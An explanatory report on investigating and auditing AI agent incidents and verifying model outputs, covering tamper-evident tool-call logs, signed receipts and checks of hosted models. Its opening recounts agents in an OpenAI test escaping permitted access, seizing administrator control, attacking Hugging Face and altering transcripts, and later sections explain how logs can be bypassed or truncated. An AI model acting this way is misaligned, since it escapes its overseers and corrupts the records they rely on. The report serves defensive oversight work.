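The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of those points. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber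 tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Lauwaert and Oimann's reasoning about the epileptic driver implies that a company that knows its agents have broken out once has a poor excuse when they do it again. But outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI's account to learn who had read the June alert and why they let the run continue.

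METR had called for more ambitious measures, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. Developers would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review these investigations. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at four large developers in a May 2026 report.

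Each investigation would first establish what happened, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether training runs had rewarded similar behaviour. Finally, it would assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner.

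| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that drove most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts or working test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for agents that used the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
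| Searching training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Judging whether the planned remedies would work | Outside the agreed scope |

Access to the internal model would have been especially useful. The investigators could read what its agents had done, but they could not run tests such as giving the agents a solvable task to see whether they still cheated. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This was a sensible precaution against another break-in, but it also prevented such tests.

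### Annual audits and embedded evaluators

The METR and Redwood investigation took place because OpenAI agreed to it. Illinois SB 315 instead requires annual audits starting in 2028, so a developer cannot decline one after a bad year. An auditor who returns every year can also check whether the company carried out the remedies it promised, a check that OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded.

But an annual audit would often come late. The first messages between OpenAI's agents date from May 2026, and the company disclosed the break-in on 21 July. An auditor arriving the following winter would depend on whatever records the company had kept. Even in August, OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to recover the times of individual actions for the full set of transcripts. An annual audit is better suited to checking whether a developer keeps usable records and acts on alerts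 than to reconstructing a fast-moving attack.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company as it develops its models, could see problems much earlier. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to hosting them, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An evaluator at OpenAI might have read the 27 June alert on the day it appeared. But OpenAI's own staff read the alert, recognised the message board and let the run continue. To change the outcome, an evaluator would have needed terms that allowed them to stop the run or report it to someone outside the company.

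Both pledges are voluntary, so the developer decides what evaluators may see and publish, much as OpenAI did in July. Evaluators who stay for months may also depend on the company's goodwill even more than visitors do. A statute could guarantee their access and their right to report, but yearly auditors cannot examine an incident as promptly as they can. In an incident like this one, the evaluator could preserve the evidence while it was fresh, and the auditor could later ask why nobody had acted on it.

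## Tamper-evident records of tool calls: the Aegis system

At OpenAI, some agents had altered the transcripts that the investigators relied on. A company can reduce this risk by having separate software check and record each tool call before it takes effect. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source program that does this for agents built with any of 14 common frameworks. Aegis treats the model as untrustworthy, because a hidden instruction in a document can lead a model to request something harmful, but anyone checking the records still has to trust Aegis itself.

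### One email through Aegis

To install Aegis, the company in the email case would add two lines to its agent's code. These lines load a library that monitors the model's responses. When a response includes a call to the email tool, the library intercepts the call and sends the tool's name and arguments to a server called the gateway. The agent then waits for the gateway's reply.

The gateway first extracts all the text in the tool call's arguments, including text nested up to 32 layers deep. It then checks that text against 22 patterns, including ones for destructive database commands, paths to password files, and personal data. Finally, it applies the company's own rules and blocks any call that breaks one. If a call breaks no rule but looks risky, the gateway marks it as pending and asks a person to decide. It allows all other calls.

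In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the email case, an agent asks to send a message that includes a customer's social security number and card number. The gateway detects both and returns "pending" after 5.9 milliseconds, although the paper's caption describes the request as allowed. The library then checks the gateway every two seconds for a reviewer's decision, for up to five minutes. Meanwhile, the agent cannot run tools or call its model. The reviewer sees the full message and the reasons for the warning, then allows or blocks the message. Yuan and colleagues do not specify what happens if nobody answers in time. An auditor would need to know this to tell whether somebody approved a message or it was sent because nobody answered.

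The gateway can only enforce what its patterns and rules express. A message describing a customer's illness in ordinary words would probably match none of the patterns. The paper's sample rule for a read-only database looks for words such as DROP, DELETE and UPDATE in capital letters. As printed, it would miss "drop table", which most databases treat as the same command, although one of the general patterns might catch it. It would also block a harmless query that reads a column called LAST_UPDATE. A log could therefore correctly show that a call complied with the rule even though the call did what the company wanted to prevent.

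If the gateway or the reviewer allows the email, the library releases the call and the mail tool runs. According to Nian and colleagues, Aegis records the tool's name, its full arguments and output, the time, and the decision. It also records blocked and pending calls, so an auditor could see that the agent rewrote an email after a refusal. The record identifies the agent that made the call but only part of the chain of people and agents that led to it.

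### What the tests show

Yuan and colleagues report three tests. In the first, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set they had assembled from published techniques and earlier benchmarks. Some attacks hid the harmful text in nested data. Aegis found this text under nine and twenty layers, and treated a call with fifty layers as suspicious because it could not search that deep.

The people who built Aegis also chose the 48 attacks used to test it, and they chose from well-known techniques. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the program works as designed against those techniques, but weak evidence that it would catch an attacker who reads the open-source code and words a request to avoid the patterns. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of those that Aegis will face, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. Yuan and colleagues accept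 that Aegis may miss new kinds of attack.

In the second test, Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%) taken from "production-like workflows". All six were database queries with an "or" in their conditions, a form that attackers also use. The rate would therefore be higher for an agent that writes many such queries, and might be close to zero for one that never uses a database. At 1.2%, an agent making 10,000 calls a day would cause about 120 false alarms. A person who has to review them all may start approving calls without reading them.

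The third test measured delay over 1,000 consecutive calls. The median was 8.3 milliseconds, and one call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice the delay, since a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. But Yuan and colleagues ran the gateway locally, and a distant server would add to the delay. These figures also exclude the time spent waiting for a reviewer, which would be far longer.

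These results suggest that companies could check and record tool calls without slowing their agents much. As evidence that better records are needed, Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which write software. The scanner, Agent Audit, searches source code for known kinds of weakness without running the code. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it.

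These findings are only indirect evidence about auditability, because the scanner counted security weaknesses, not what the projects record. A project with no findings might keep no log at all, and a tool that accepts unchecked input can still log every call in full. Nian and colleagues argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. This is plausible, since an attacker who gets in through an unchecked tool may also gain access to the log. But only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The scan covered public code, and companies that deploy it may add their own logging. Nian and colleagues' research group developed both the scanner and Aegis, and they say independent replication would strengthen their case.

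### A chain of three entries

None of the three tests involved tampering with Aegis's log, so its reliability has to be judged from its design. Aegis keeps its records in a hash chain, in which each new hash depends on the previous hash and the new entry:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its hash and H is the hash function. The chain is easy to check by hand with a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

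| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Opened customer file 412 | 37 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| Sent 88 rows of data to an outside service | 37 × 412 + 88 = 15,332 | 332 |
| Sent email number 305 | 37 × 332 + 305 = 12,589 | 589 |

Suppose an employee wants to play down the disclosure and changes 88 rows to 8. An auditor who repeats the calculation for the second entry gets 37 × 412 + 8 = 15,252, which gives a hash of 252, but the log has 332. If the employee also changes the stored hash to 252, the second entry passes but the third fails, because 37 × 252 + 305 = 9,629 gives 629 instead of 589. To hide the change, the employee must recalculate every later hash.

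The toy function is too weak for real use. For example, 1,088 rows would also produce 332, so someone could make that change without changing the hash. Aegis uses SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. It also signs each hash with a secret key assigned to the agent. An employee who can edit the database but lacks the key could calculate the hashes 252 and 629 but could not sign them.

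A hash chain protects only the fields that go into the hash. In the code that Yuan and colleagues print, these are the record's identifier, the agent's identifier, the tool call, the time, and the previous hash. The gateway's decision and the tool's output are not listed. Unless the tool-call field includes them, someone with access to the database could change "block" to "allow" and every hash and signature would still pass verification. The printed code is simplified and the released program may protect more fields, so anyone relying on the log to show who approved an email would need to check that program.

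### Rewritten chains and missing calls

Someone who holds the signing key can alter the record and still produce a valid chain. They change 88 to 8, recalculate the hashes as 412, 252 and 629, and sign them again. The new chain is consistent, so only someone who had kept a copy of the old hash, 589, could tell that it had changed. The company would normally control the keys, so Aegis's signatures protect the company against an intruder or an employee without the key, but do not protect a customer against the company. Nian and colleagues place Aegis in the top grade of their four-level scale for protecting evidence, but the grade does not depend on who holds the key.

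Removing the most recent entries is even easier. If someone deletes the third entry in the example, the remaining hashes, 412 and 332, are still correct. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposal for agents that work across several organisations, includes a short test of its own log. The log exposed a forged signature and changes to an entry's time, tool, model and other fields, but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. This gap matters because a company may discover a leak within minutes, while the incriminating entries are still the latest ones.

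The usual remedy is to give an outsider the latest hash, as Zhang suggests for PunkGo, and the number of entries. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that makes its latest hash available so its operator can store it in a public log or in storage that forbids changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes using a blockchain for the same purpose. Either method would reveal the change from 589 to 629, but only if the hash was deposited before the change. A company that deposits its hash once an hour has up to an hour to rewrite the latest entries.

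A deposit cannot reveal a call that never reached the logger. If the company's agent used a tool to run a script that contacted the mail server directly, Aegis would check and record the request to run the script, but the log would have no entry for the email. Yuan and colleagues explicitly exclude calls that bypass their library. The library also runs inside the agent's own program, so an agent able to modify that program might switch it off.

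In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) try to close this gap by controlling credentials. In their design, only one component holds the passwords and keys needed to change anything, and it acts only when a gateway has signed an approval. A script could not send the email itself because it would not have the mail password. A separate recorder seals the log entry before the change takes effect.

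The Aegis record links an action to a contract stating what the agent may do and until when, the gateway's decision, the resulting change, the order of events, and the inputs needed to replay the run. In the paper's example, an agent may look up share prices but may not trade. If it tries to place an order, the gateway refuses, and any trade recorded as following from that request makes the whole run invalid. An unrecorded trade would not invalidate the run, because the checking program can only examine what is in the record.

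Rhodes and Kang prove that an attacker could get an improper run past the checks only by forging a signature, finding two inputs with the same hash, or exploiting a failure in how the company set up the system. A missing entry is a setup failure, and stronger cryptography would not make it less likely. Sole control of a company's passwords would not have stopped the agents in the RubyGems case, because they used services open to anyone. A company would also have to restrict its agents' network access. The design exists only as a preliminary prototype on one machine. The prototype rejected the bypasses and alterations its developers tried, and added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal run.

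### Matching an agent's claims to its sources

A complete log of actions can still leave doubt about the words in a message. Suppose the email promises a refund within 30 days and cites the company's policy. Even if the citation is real and the log is intact, the sentence may have come from a different run, or the company may have changed the policy since. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) bind together the exact sentence, the steps that led to it, the passage it cites, and the version of the source.

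They tested this by moving parts of one receipt into another, for example attaching a claim to the wrong run. Their checking program caught 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. When they moved a claim, the full receipt exposed the change in 99% of cases, compared with 18% for a citation and a separate log. Both methods kept a citation and a log, so the gain comes from connecting the records.

A valid receipt does not establish that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues tested a simple word comparison on 16 claims designed to fool it, and it accepted all 16. They therefore check support separately from integrity, but their better method still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims in a larger test. They also assume that the recorder is honest.

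### Receipts from the service at the other end

All of these records come from the side that runs the agent. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead. Its protocol, Sello, is meant for people whose agents run on someone else's computers, so it distinguishes the agent's owner from its operator.

When an agent calls a service, it normally presents a token showing that it has permission. A Sello token also includes the owner's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key. After carrying out or refusing the request, the service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts these details so that only the owner can read them, signs the receipt with its own key, and adds it to a public append-only log. The owner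 can later search the log for receipts linked to the token, check the signatures and decrypt the contents.

The operator cannot forge or alter these receipts without a service's key. If someone steals a key, the service can revoke it, and owners will then reject any receipt signed with it that entered the public log after the revocation. They use the log's time rather than the time written on the receipt, because the thief could backdate the receipt.

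But the checker then has to trust the service. In the email case, the outside service that supplied sensitive data might have an incentive to issue a receipt suggesting it sent something harmless. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, which helps only if several took part and they are not colluding. A service also cannot provide evidence of events it was not involved in, such as a reviewer's approval or an earlier draft that the gateway blocked, so the operator's log is still necessary for those.

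Sello also does not guarantee a complete record. An agent that deletes a file on its own machine calls no service, so nobody issues a receipt. The operator of the public log might also return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Owners could download the whole log or search several independent ones, but the current version of Sello has no way to prove that a set of results is complete.

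The choice of who can read the receipts also matters. In the email case, the company both owns and operates the agent, so the person who complained could not decrypt the receipts without the company's cooperation or a court order. The company could also claim to have lost its key, without which none of its past receipts can be read.

Sello is largely untested. Figuera measured the cryptographic steps on one laptop, with a mock log instead of a public one. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking it about 0.28. Persuading services to take part is harder, because they would have to do extra work to create evidence that someone might use against them. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

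Most other proposals leave signing to the operator's side. Figuera compares Sello with seven of them and concludes that none has the receiving service sign in the way Sello requires. That may slightly understate what one of them, Signet, does, since the server that receives the call can sign its response with its own key. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes receipts signed by both the agent and the service that enforces its rules, with a reference to the version of the rules in force. That reference would help an auditor who needs to know which rules applied when the agent acted. But if one company controls both keys, the second signature offers outsiders little extra protection.

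| Design | Who makes the record | What an outside checker must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | The operator's gateway | The operator, its keys, and that every call passes through the library |
| Hash chain with deposits outside the company | The operator | The operator until each deposit, and then whoever holds the deposited hash |
| Proof of Execution | A recorder on the operator's side | The gateway, the recorder, and that no other component can make changes |
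| Sello | The service that receives the call | That service, the list of services' keys, and the completeness of the log's search results |

### Records that reveal less

Aegis keeps the full arguments of blocked calls, so the customer's card number would remain in the log even if a reviewer stopped the email. In the printed code, the hash covers the whole tool call, so deleting the number later would break the chain just as tampering would.

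Some designs log hashes instead of content. *Governed MCP* (2026) stores a hash of each call's arguments along with the time, the agent, the tool and the decision. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) hashes both arguments and results, and a program on the operator's side signs them. This would work fairly well for the email, because an investigator could hash the recipient's copy and compare, provided the mail system had not changed even a space. But nobody outside the company has a copy of the database results, so an investigator could not tell from the hash alone which customers' records the agent had read.

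Hashes also protect short, predictable data poorly. There are fewer than a billion possible US Social Security numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches. Adding a long random value to the number before hashing prevents this, as long as the company stores that value separately and keeps it secret.

*aiAuthZ* stores the content encrypted and computes the chain from hashes of the content and the decisions. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content but keeps the entries, so the chain still passes verification. An auditor could then prove that the company had allowed a message, but could no longer read it in the log. The retention period therefore has to be long enough to cover late complaints and meet any legal minimum.

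Sello publishes its receipts, so it has to encrypt them from the start, but some information remains visible. Anyone can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts share a token. Without decrypting anything, an observer might work out that one agent contacts a clinic's booking system every week. Changing tokens often would make this pattern harder to see, but it would also make it easier for the owner to lose track of receipts, because finding them requires a copy of each old token.

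## Checking which model produced an output: the Token-DiFR test

A log like the one Aegis keeps can record the name of the model behind an email, but the name is only what the operator's software entered. Many companies rent their agents' models from a host, a firm that runs models on its own machines and sends back the text. If the company in the email case did this, neither it nor an auditor could tell from the text whether the host had used the promised model, a cheaper version or an altered one.

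Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a host could cut its costs by secretly serving a smaller model. A subtler way to save is quantisation, which rounds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that each takes fewer bits to store. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounded weights usually produce similar text, but they can change individual decisions.

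Faults can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug that went undetected for weeks at Anthropic. The bug stopped Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely next token, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which some hosts' versions of the model were only 61–72% similar to the reference version in how they called tools. A different tool call may lead an agent to send a different email. If the host had changed the model, the company could also argue that its own safety tests had covered a different one.

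### Why the same model can write different text

Giving the same prompt to a trusted copy of the model and comparing the texts can't show whether a host used that model, because an honest host may also return different text. A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. The software then picks one at random, favouring high scores, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, but the text can still vary. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero, on a model with 235 billion weights, produced 80 different texts.

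Much of this variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

The order changes because hosts process many customers' requests in batches to keep their graphics processors (GPUs) busy, and the GPU software splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits in a batch with five others than in a batch with fifty. Different GPUs and software versions add further variation. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, the other requests in the batch can also affect which parts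 process a token.

These differences rarely change which token the model picks unless two tokens are nearly tied. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again in changing batches, and compared the 512-token replies. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical, but after the first mismatch the texts diverged almost immediately because the model was now continuing a different sentence. An auditor who only compared texts would therefore accuse many honest hosts.

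### How the test works

Karvonen and colleagues' test, Token-DiFR (short for "token divergence from reference"), removes the deliberate randomness and tolerates the rest. The host and the checker first agree on the model, its numerical precision, the sampling settings and a seed, a number that a program uses to generate a repeatable series of random numbers. It is safer for the customer to choose the seed, because a host could otherwise write the text first and then search for a seed that fits it.

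The host then generates its reply as usual. The checker feeds the prompt and the entire reply into a trusted copy of the model. For each position, the checker works out which token the copy would have chosen next, given the tokens the host already produced, so one mismatch does not affect the comparison at later positions. The checker can also process all the positions at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating the tokens one by one.

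Most current software makes its random choice by adding noise to the logits. For a candidate token *i* with logit ℓᵢ, the software calculates

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number that depends on the seed. It then picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to drawing each token with the probability that the model gives it. If the host returned token t* and the trusted copy would have picked t̂, the divergence at that position is

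δ = z(t̂) − z(t*)

If they picked the same token, δ is 0.

For example, an agent has written "Your refund is" and has three candidates for the next token. The temperature is 1, so each total is the logit plus the noise.

| Candidate | Logit in the trusted copy | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| pending | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| refused | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

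The trusted copy picks "pending". A host secretly running a 4-bit version might get logits of 2.3, 1.3 and 0.6. With the same noise, its totals are 2.4, 2.2 and 0.3, so it returns "approved". The checker never sees the host's logits, but can calculate from the returned word alone that the divergence is 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4.

Without the seed, "approved" would look unremarkable, since the promised model would produce it about 53% of the time. But an honest host using the seed should return "pending" unless another total is almost as high. If the noise for "approved" had been 0.49, its total would have been 2.49 and the divergence only 0.01, so a rounding difference could have changed the output.

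A single token is weak evidence, so the checker caps extreme values and averages the divergence over many tokens. If the 4-bit version diverges by 0.4 on ten of 300 tokens, its average is about 0.013. If the honest host diverges by 0.01 on three near-ties, its average is 0.0001. To set the threshold, the checker runs the promised model on trusted machines of every kind it will accept and measures how high the averages go. In this example, a threshold of 0.005 would catch the 4-bit version and clear the honest host.

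### What the test detected

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer. For the honest runs, they varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the software. They then introduced one fault at a time: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache (the model's stored working data about the text so far), a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

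They report the results as an AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
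|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

With 300 tokens, about the length of a long email, the 4-bit version had the higher score in all but about seven of every 10,000 pairs. But the AUC covers every possible threshold, including those that would flag many honest hosts. Karvonen and colleagues also report a stricter version limited to thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. On that measure, the 4-bit result at 300 tokens falls to 0.977 and the 8-bit cache result to 0.587, which is little better than guessing.

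The test needs many tokens because even the 4-bit versions chose the same token as the trusted copy 92–93% of the time, and a matching token gives no evidence of a fault. For routine use, Karvonen and colleagues suggest batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. A batch that size might contain fifty emails, so a pass would be good evidence that the host usually ran the promised model. It would be weaker evidence about the disputed email, because a host that switched models only for that email might still pass.

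The test is harder to evade than methods that don't use a seed. Cross-entropy, one such method, measures how improbable the host's tokens are under the trusted copy. A host can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model until its tokens are, on average, as probable as expected. Against this attack, cross-entropy did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. However, cross-entropy was better at detecting the change of temperature in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so it makes sense to use both.

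A host running the correct model could still fail the test because of its choice of software. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, their usual serving program, the average divergence before capping was 0.06, higher than the 4-bit version's 0.05. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model and argue that users must decide whether such differences are acceptable. That is reasonable, but an agreement between a company and its host would then have to name the software as well as the model.

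Caution is also needed because the researchers fitted each detector to the fault it was meant to detect, whereas an auditor usually does not know what a host has changed. They used half of the data for fitting and the other half for testing. The fitting probably did not inflate the results much for large faults, since each detector used only one score, but the best way to cap the scores differed between quantisation and rare bugs.

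### Checking real hosts

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the test on five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They sent each 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, which requires no seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens. Groq's score was close to that of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more.

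These higher scores do not show that the three companies were cheating. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template with a different system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), which probably explains much of the divergence. The test can establish that a host departed from the agreed set-up, but someone still has to find out how it did so and whether this made the answers worse.

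A dishonest host could also recognise requests at temperature zero and use the good model only for those. To check ordinary traffic, the customer must be able to set the seed and know how the host picks tokens. Few of these conditions are technically difficult to meet, since common serving programs such as vLLM already accept a seed. However, Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a popular shortcut in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to accept or reject.

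Token-DiFR's main restriction is that the checker needs a copy of the model. Developers can use it to check companies that host their models, and anyone can use it on a downloadable model, but a customer who rents a closed model has no copy to compare against. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) covers audits that a customer can run from the returned text alone. In one of its comparisons, a simple classifier of character patterns separated quantised versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model from the original almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the 8-billion-weight model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tests a method that relies on summaries the host releases. That method also did poorly on a small model, catching only 3.6% of cases in which an 8-bit version of Qwen-1.5B had written code, at a false-alarm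 rate of 1%.

**Using the model's activations.** Comparing tokens is a coarse test, since a damaged model often produces the right token anyway. Karvonen and colleagues therefore propose a variant, Activation-DiFR, that compares activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model. A modern language model has at least 4,096 of these per token, so the host and the checker each compress them to a few numbers using the same random projection. The test then measures the distance between the two results. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 after two tokens. The variant needs no shared seed, but the host has to modify its software to save and send the compressed activations.

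Activation-DiFR shows that the promised model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. An employee of the host could write an email by hand, run it through the correct model and send activations that match perfectly. This takes at least as much computation as generating the email with the promised model, so Activation-DiFR removes the financial motive for using a cheaper one. To stop someone who wanted to forge a particular message, the checker would also need Token-DiFR.

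### Making the computation exactly repeatable

If the host eliminates rounding differences, the checker needs no statistics. A rerun then reproduces an honest host's output byte for byte, so a single difference reveals a fault. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that works this way. Each request fixes the model, software package, GPU type, driver version and seed, and the GPU software always adds numbers in the same order.

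After running the model, an EigenAI operator signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes it with an encrypted copy of both. For a limited period, anyone can challenge the result. If someone does, a committee of other operators decrypts the request inside protected areas of their processors, runs it again and votes on whether the output is identical. If fewer than two-thirds confirm it, the original operator loses money it deposited.

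The deposit is meant to make cheating unprofitable. If an operator gains G by cheating, loses S when caught, and faces a check with probability p, its expected gain is

(1 − p) × G − p × S

An operator that stands to gain $100 and lose $900 would break even if it expected to be checked one time in ten, and would lose money if checked more often. The scheme is closer to a fine than to compensation, because the forfeited deposit goes mainly to the challenger and the committee. The customer who suffered from the false output receives nothing unless they made the challenge.

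In the company's own tests, 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of GPU all matched. Reruns on an older type of GPU never matched, so a checker must have the same type of GPU as the original machine. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the engineers turned on error correction. Checkers have to trust that at least two-thirds of the committee, weighted by deposits, is honest and that the processors' protected areas are secure.

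Alves and colleagues say that exact repetition made EigenAI's responses only about 1.8% slower. Gond and colleagues found a much larger slowdown in SGLang, a popular serving program, whose repeatable mode processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second. The two results are hard to compare because EigenAI uses different software and its figure is for small batches of eight requests. In busy services, which depend on large and changing batches, the slowdown may well be closer to what Gond and colleagues measured.

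SGLang also slows every request in a batch even if only one must be repeatable. In one trial, a server produced 931 tokens per second when handling eleven ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the eleven had to be repeatable. With LLM-42, Gond and colleagues' system, it produced 911. LLM-42 generates text the fast way, then recalculates the tokens of repeatable requests in groups of fixed size. If a token differs, LLM-42 discards it and everything after it, and continues from the last correct point. On the hardest set of requests, when all had to be repeatable, it had to regenerate about 11% of the tokens.

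LLM-42 calls the part that recalculates tokens a "verifier", but this verifier runs on the host's server and only makes the output repeatable. An outside auditor would still have to rerun the request on a trusted machine with the same set-up. Host and auditor could save money by using the repeatable mode only for consequential actions, such as sending an email outside the company, provided they chose those requests before knowing which would cause trouble.

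### Hardware attestation: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Attestation identifies the software before it handles a request, so nobody has to rerun the request to check. One example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024 for AI tasks too demanding for a phone or laptop. Its main purpose is privacy, but its attestation can also show a customer which software will produce an answer.

Apple publishes the hashes of each software release in a public, append-only log and makes the software available for researchers to inspect. Each server provides a signed attestation and its public encryption key. Before sending anything, the user's device checks the signature and looks for the software's hashes in the log. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it.

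This is convenient because the user's device doesn't need a copy of the model or a second run. But the attestation identifies the model only if it covers the weights. The user also has to trust Apple a lot, because Apple designs the chips, builds the servers, writes the software and vouches for the keys. The public log limits what Apple could do unnoticed, because Apple would have to list even a special version signed for one user where researchers could find it.

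Private Cloud Compute would be less helpful for investigating an email a month later. Apple designed it to keep no user data after answering a request, so it has no record of what the model did. A company that wanted to use attestation as evidence would have to save the signed statement with its own copy of the request and the reply, and show that they belonged together.

Attestation also depends on the physical security of the server. In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat protections on widely used Intel and AMD server chips by attaching inexpensive equipment to the connection between processor and memory. In some cases, the attacker could extract the keys that sign attestations, which would allow them to forge attestations for software that the server was not running.

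Those attacks, which did not involve Apple's chips, expose a weakness in using attestation to check a host. The host owns the machines, so the party under suspicion has the best opportunity to tamper with them. The risk may be small with a large cloud company that has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, but it is greater with an unknown operator running a server in a rented room. Services like EigenAI, which rely on protected processors to keep customers' data secret during a challenge, would have to consider this when choosing their committees.

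### Proving the computation mathematically

With a cryptographic proof, the checker does not have to trust the host's hardware. The host publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a value that works like a hash and prevents the host from changing the weights later. With each reply, the host supplies a proof that the committed model produced this text from this prompt. The checker can verify the proof without having the weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, as *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains. A developer could then prove which model it had used while keeping the weights secret.

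To build such a proof, the host's software expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers. The checker tests random combinations of these equations rather than checking each one separately. If any equation is false, a random combination will almost certainly fail.

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues considered these proofs too slow to be practical, citing an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights would take 18 days. The latest systems are far faster.

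| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large, under a billion weights | 32 processor threads | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | GPU | 388 seconds for one run |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | One GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | One GPU | About 111 tokens per second |

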